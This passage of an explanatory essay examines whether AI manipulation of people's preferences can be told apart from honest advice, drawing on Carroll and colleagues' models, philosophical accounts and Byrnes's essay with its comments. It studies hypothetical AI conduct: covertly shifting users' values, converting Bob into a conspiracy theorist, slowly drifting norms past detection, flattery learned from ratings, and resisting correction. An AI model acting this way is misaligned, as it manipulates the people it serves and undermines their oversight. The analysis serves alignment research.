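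The book experiment could be adapted to test an option-preserving objective directly. A dollar leaves a person with more options than a book does, so an assistant trained to maximise people's later empowerment might have a reason to talk them into taking the dollar. Researchers could ask participants which they wanted, then have some talk to the assistant and give the others neutral descriptions, and count how many in each group changed their minds. A few weeks later, they could ask those who switched whether they were glad they had.

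## Whether manipulation can be distinguished from honest advice

Researchers who ask people weeks later whether they are glad they switched are judging the assistant by preferences it has already influenced, and someone it had brainwashed would say yes. Judging the assistant by what people wanted beforehand is too strict, because it also penalizes honest information that changes what they care about. Any rule against preference shaping therefore needs a standard for which changes are acceptable.

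### One briefing judged by five standards

Suppose the AI's briefing consists of true stories about people harmed by slow software, such as a patient whose test results arrived a day late. All the principals understand the buttons. Before hearing the stories, 50 of the 100 principals valued carefulness more than speed. Afterward, 49 of those 50 value speed more, so 99 principals press "keep".

Suppose also that if the AI had said nothing, forty of those fifty would have come to prefer speed within a month, just from waiting for the older software every day. If all hundred principals had instead thought about the question for years, knowing every relevant fact, suppose seventy would have preferred carefulness (the original fifty and twenty of the others).

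The table counts the principals who end up with the software that each standard favours for them:

| Standard | Without the briefing | With the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| What they wanted before the briefing | 100 | 51 |
| What they want after the briefing | 51 | 100 |
| What they would have wanted a month later without the AI | 60 | 91 |
| What they would conclude after long reflection | 80 | 31 |

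The same true stories look helpful by two of these standards and harmful by the other two. The principals could also judge the conversation itself, but their answer would depend on whether they were asked before or after it. Many would object if the AI announced that it was about to tell them moving stories until they cared less about mistakes, but the same people might call the conversation eye-opening afterwards.

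Comparing people with what they would have wanted without the AI also faces the objections to Harms's penalty, such as the case of an advertiser who would have changed them anyway. Using what they would want after long reflection avoids those objections. Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thinks this standard deserves consideration, but he asks whether such reflection has a definite result, whether someone with unlimited time to think would go mad, and whether anyone would like the outcome. He also has no idea how to train the kind of AI he works on to aim for it. An AI that did aim for it would have to guess what its principal would eventually want, and it might resist correction by a principal who did not yet want that.

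A commenter on Byrnes's essay outlined a more elaborate standard, which they attributed, with low confidence, to the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The AI considers every action it could take and the future versions of the principal that each would lead to. It takes an action only if all those versions, taken together, approve of it. Suppose the AI could give ten different briefings, only one of which would change the principal's values. The versions who heard the other nine could ask an honest AI what the tenth would have done to them. If they objected, they would outnumber the converted version nine to one.

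But the result depends on how the designer weights the AI's possible actions. If the persuasive briefing has a hundred possible wordings and each counts as a separate action, the converted versions outnumber the rest a hundred to nine. The commenter acknowledged that choosing these weights was one of the difficulties.

### A formal model of changing wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model to compare standards like these. AI researchers usually describe a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what each action leads to and one reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state, θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how the person judges results, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two parts of the usual description then change:

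- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. The AI's action can therefore change the person as well as the world.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how the person would score that step if they were in cognitive state θ. Each cognitive state has its own reward function.

A designer still has to decide which cognitive state should judge each step. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to normal. He scores the AI's actions like this:

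| Bob's cognitive state | The AI does nothing | The AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out normal and the interaction lasts three steps. The total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose scores count | The AI never shows them | The AI always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
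| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

An AI that maximised the total of Bob's scores over three steps would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because his enthusiasm in the last two steps would outweigh his objection in the first. Over two steps, it would leave him alone, because that would total 20 and converting him would total 0.

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and has an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she scores it at 100 and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Someone could reasonably think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other AI should leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only these numbers can give both answers, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

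One reply is that the model should include whatever distinguishes the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could get all that information from people. They point out that their reward functions cannot directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. Bob can score what the AI shows him but not how much he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. Diana, even while tired, might wish she were someone who exercised. A model that recorded such wishes might distinguish the two cases.

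### Eight ways to decide whose wants count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. In the third column, Bob starts out normal and the AI plans at least three steps ahead, except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Does the AI turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
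| Final | The person at the end | Yes | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person at the start | No | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | No | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their cognitive state develops | No | Often permits only inaction |
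| Myopic | The person now, ignoring all later steps | No | Still favours influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | The designer must know which version is right |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than without the AI | No | Often permits only inaction |

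An AI that serves a person's initial wants can still have a reason to change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An AI that served his initial wants would push him to become one, and would keep encouraging him even though he would then dislike being a poet and score every further step at −10. The natural-shifts objective has the same result, since without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

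The paper's own proposal is unambiguous improvement, called ParetoUD. It resembles Turner's non-obstruction condition, except that it also counts wants the person doesn't have but could acquire. This can rule out honest help. Suppose a principal wants the careful software, and the buttons have no labels. If the AI explains the buttons, her chance of getting the careful software rises from 50% to 100%. But if some briefing could have made her want the fast software, the explanation must also be judged by that want. By that standard, it lowers the chance of a good result from 50% to 0%, so the AI must stay silent.

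Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. But the examples also assume that the designer already knows all of a person's possible reward functions, which no real designer does. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose wants should count.

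The problem is easier when the AI misleads people without changing what they value. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could score each result as the person would if their beliefs were correct. By that test, the original slanted briefing fails for 49 principals. The true stories about slow software pass because the principals who heard them have no false beliefs to correct.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

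Designers could instead look at how the AI influenced someone. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues examined four possible marks of manipulation and found problems with all of them.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It can also manipulate people without that incentive, for example by copying a slanted style from product announcements. Some incentives to change people are harmless. Developers who reward a tutoring system for improving students' learning give it an incentive to change what students believe, which it must do to be useful.

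Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers have not agreed on how to check this, and in a language model the relevant plans are hard to find. Leaving intent out also causes a problem, because a definition of manipulation would then cover a system that did something covert and harmful once, at random, while exploring during training.

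Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tactic that fits neither category, in which Irving nags Tonya until she does what he wants. Tonya knows what he is doing and never agreed to it, but he hasn't taken away her other choices. Hidden influence can also be innocent. For example, a student rarely knows why a tutoring system chose the next exercise. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation that is sometimes counterproductive.

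*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) narrows the definition of manipulation to covert steering towards an objective that the AI hides from the user. It measures the effect by how far users' beliefs shift. Honest advice shifts beliefs too, so the size of a shift cannot distinguish it from manipulation. An AI could also escape the definition by telling principals, "I would like you to keep this update, and these stories may persuade you". It would then be hiding nothing, but the stories might still change 49 minds.

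The remaining mark of manipulation is harm. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The briefing about slow software left the 49 converts in the first table worse off by what they wanted before and better off by what they want now, so whether it harmed them depends on which preferences are used to judge.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

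Philosophers have mostly defined manipulation between people as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each definition fits many ordinary cases but has counterexamples.

Suppose a candidate with no religious faith fills his speeches with scripture to make devout voters think he is one of them. This manipulation depends on the voters' reason rather than bypassing it, because they have to notice the references and work out what sort of person would make them. The slanted briefing on the software update also relies on principals to draw sensible conclusions from a misleading selection of facts.

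The philosopher Robert Noggle's trickery account handles both of these cases. On this account, a manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is a mistake. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account but argues that it fails. Emotional blackmail is a hard case for it. Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she does what he wants. She is right to believe him, and her distress may be proportionate to what she would lose.

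The view that manipulation is a form of pressure explains emotional blackmail well, but it doesn't explain gaslighting, in which Irving makes Tonya doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his. She may feel no pressure and be grateful for his advice.

Forbidding all three kinds of influence would also forbid showing smokers a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs, which works through fear and tells most of them nothing new, but which many people consider acceptable. The trickery account has a further problem when the influencer is an AI, because whether influence counts as trickery depends on what the influencer thinks is a mistake. An AI that sincerely believed speed matters more than carefulness could convert every principal to that view without tricking any of them.

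### Byrnes's argument that the concept may refer to nothing

Byrnes suspects that these definitions fail because there is nothing precise to define. He first argues that when an animal or a person keeps surprising us, we tend to treat the unpredictability as part of its nature instead of as a limit on our knowledge. We often can't predict how someone will reach for a mug, but we can predict that they will end up drinking the coffee. We say they want that predictable outcome, and we intuitively treat the wanting as having no cause.

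Someone who learns that a hormone from an empty stomach is making them hungry may feel slightly like a puppet, as if they had lost some of their freedom. On Byrnes's account, people judge manipulation in the same way, by tracing the causes of an act back to somebody's free will. If they trace it to someone else's will rather than the actor's own, they call it manipulation. They also tend to call influence "counsel" if it seems good and "manipulation" if it seems bad.

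A principal's preferences have causes outside her, so tracing those causes does not show where her own choice begins. For example, a briefing might change her preference from carefulness to speed. Her original preference came from her upbringing, her job and perhaps a bad experience with a computer, and her new one came from all of these plus the briefing.

People can overlook the causes of each other's decisions because they predict each other badly. Byrnes expects that a very capable AI could not overlook them, because its concepts would come to match how the world works. It would understand a principal's decisions, and even her deepest wants, as results of her biology and circumstances, including whatever the AI had said to her. He compares such an AI to a programmer writing interface code or someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no notion of letting the code or the rocks decide for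 themselves.

Suppose such an AI can foresee what a principal will want after each briefing it could give, and what she will want if it stays silent. An instruction to let her make up her own mind would then not single out any of its options. The AI could ignore the effects of its words, but Byrnes rejects this because a good teacher has to care about those effects. If developers had trained the AI to avoid manipulation, the rule would depend on a concept that no longer matched anything in the AI's understanding of people, so it would stop limiting the AI's plans.

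Byrnes considers one way to defend the concept of agency. Temperature is useful to observers who cannot track every particle, and agency may likewise be a real pattern that only imperfect observers need. On this view, which he takes from the researcher Abram Demski, an agent is something whose results we can predict better than its methods. Byrnes finds this intriguing but says it does not help with manipulation, because someone an AI had brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would still count as an agent if she pursued them with ingenious plans.

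Byrnes guesses that manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility probably have no precise definition, or at least none that would help make AI safe. His essay is about brain-like AI, and he declines to comment on language models.

### Does the argument need free will?

Commenters on Byrnes's essay replied that one can describe manipulation without mentioning free will. One defined deceptive manipulation as a case where A tells H falsehoods or partial truths, H predictably forms false beliefs, and H acts on them in a way that serves A's preferences over H's own. Byrnes answered that he wanted readers to take seriously the possibility that no definition exists, not to prove it. He contrasted this with socks, which are hard to define mathematically but whose existence nobody doubts.

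The commenter's definition covers the slanted briefing well, but not the briefing that changes what principals want, because it compares H's action with preferences assumed to be settled. Another commenter noted that control theory, the mathematics of systems such as thermostats, can describe what a system is aiming for without denying that the aim has causes. That answers the point about free will, but a thermostat has a definite target, and people are often still working out what they want. The argument therefore depends less on free will than on people's wants being unsettled, which also makes it so hard to choose among standards.

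Another commenter argued that a precise idea of non-manipulation must exist, because intelligent systems need one internally. General intelligence seems to work by splitting problems into smaller ones and giving each to a different part of the system. One part could often solve its own problem better by making the other parts work on it too, but if the parts kept overwriting each other's goals, the system could never finish anything complicated. Any powerful AI must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and there may be one natural way to do it. The commenter admitted that this argument was "frustratingly non-constructive", since it does not identify the method.

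Byrnes doubted that minds contain such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out might think of using the dryer on its highest heat, but they reject the idea because they still have in mind that they want to look nice, and the heat would shrink the sweater. He compared this to looking at one corner of a painting while remaining aware of the rest. The commenter replied that people often do lose sight of their larger goals. Someone else pointed out that the puzzle doesn't require separate parts. A person who needs to buy food might tie a string around their finger as a reminder, but would not seriously consider making themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more.

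Even if every capable mind has such a method, it might not carry over to people. A part of a mind has a definite task, so the rest of the system can tell when something else has replaced that task. A principal may have no such task to check against when the AI's stories lead her to value speed. One commenter suggested that the parts keep to their tasks because each can consider only a limited set of actions. A part that plans a trip to the shop can consider turning left at the light but not rewriting the mind's other goals. An adviser is harder to restrict because the sentences that inform a principal can also change what she values.

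Byrnes raises a different objection to his own argument, that people are often reliably helpful even though they use the flawed concept. A young AI might develop the same intuitions and do a lot of useful work before it outgrew them. He is not reassured, because people who become good at predicting how to change others' desires mostly use the skill and call it "inspiration" or "charismatic leadership". An AI could similarly classify whatever it wanted to do as advice.

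### Learning from people's judgements

Developers could stop trying to define manipulation and train an AI to predict which interactions people would consider manipulative. Byrnes expects anyone who works on language models to see this as the obvious solution.

The developers would still have to decide when to ask people for their judgment. If people rate a briefing after hearing it, the AI learns to satisfy the wants that the briefing gave them. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training language models on human ratings to their final-reward objective, and they suggest that this training may explain why models flatter people. Byrnes thinks people should judge an interaction before it happens, because a brainwashed person is happy about it afterwards.

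In their paper on the marks of manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people both before and after they change. A social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. If the AI needed approval both times, Bob would be protected, because he objects beforehand. But Diana's trainer would have to leave her on the couch unless it had asked her on a day when she had more energy. Carroll and colleagues add that companies have a financial reason to ignore some of these answers.

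A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed telling the AI not to manipulate you by your own standards and to report any borderline cases. Another imagined an AI that followed this instruction but also slightly preferred a future full of pink ponies. It would search for conversations that led to more ponies and that you would not consider manipulative at the time, though you might be appalled by them if you saw the plan from outside. The first commenter replied that an AI that sincerely wanted to respect your standards would not look for ways around them. They disagreed about whether training can produce such an AI, and the second commenter was pessimistic because training tends to give an AI some desire for approval in its own right.

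People's standards can also shift. Byrnes worries about an AI that wants to follow social norms but also wants a particular outcome. It might slowly move the norms towards that outcome without ever breaking them or intending to change them. Suppose slant is measured from 0 to 100, and principals call a briefing manipulative only if its slant is more than five points above what they are used to. If each month's briefing is five points more slanted than the last, the slant can rise from 0 to 100 in twenty months without anyone objecting.

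Retraining the AI on new judgements every month would not catch this, because the judgements shift along with the briefings. Using only the first month's judgements would keep the slant at five points, but the AI would then never learn from principals who had since learned to spot a trick they used to miss. Byrnes thinks an AI with good values might notice that it was gradually changing people's standards and stop, but he is not sure it would.

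Another commenter proposed training the AI to predict how people would change their minds through a process they already trust. Someone may trust what they would conclude after a month of study, but not what they would want after taking heroin. In the running example, principals could say in advance that they would trust a week of trying both versions and talking to colleagues. The AI would predict what they would think after that week and try to bring them to the same view in ten minutes. The commenter accepted that it is still an open question what makes such a process trustworthy. The principals would also have to choose the process before the AI had influenced them, because the AI could otherwise shape which processes they trust.
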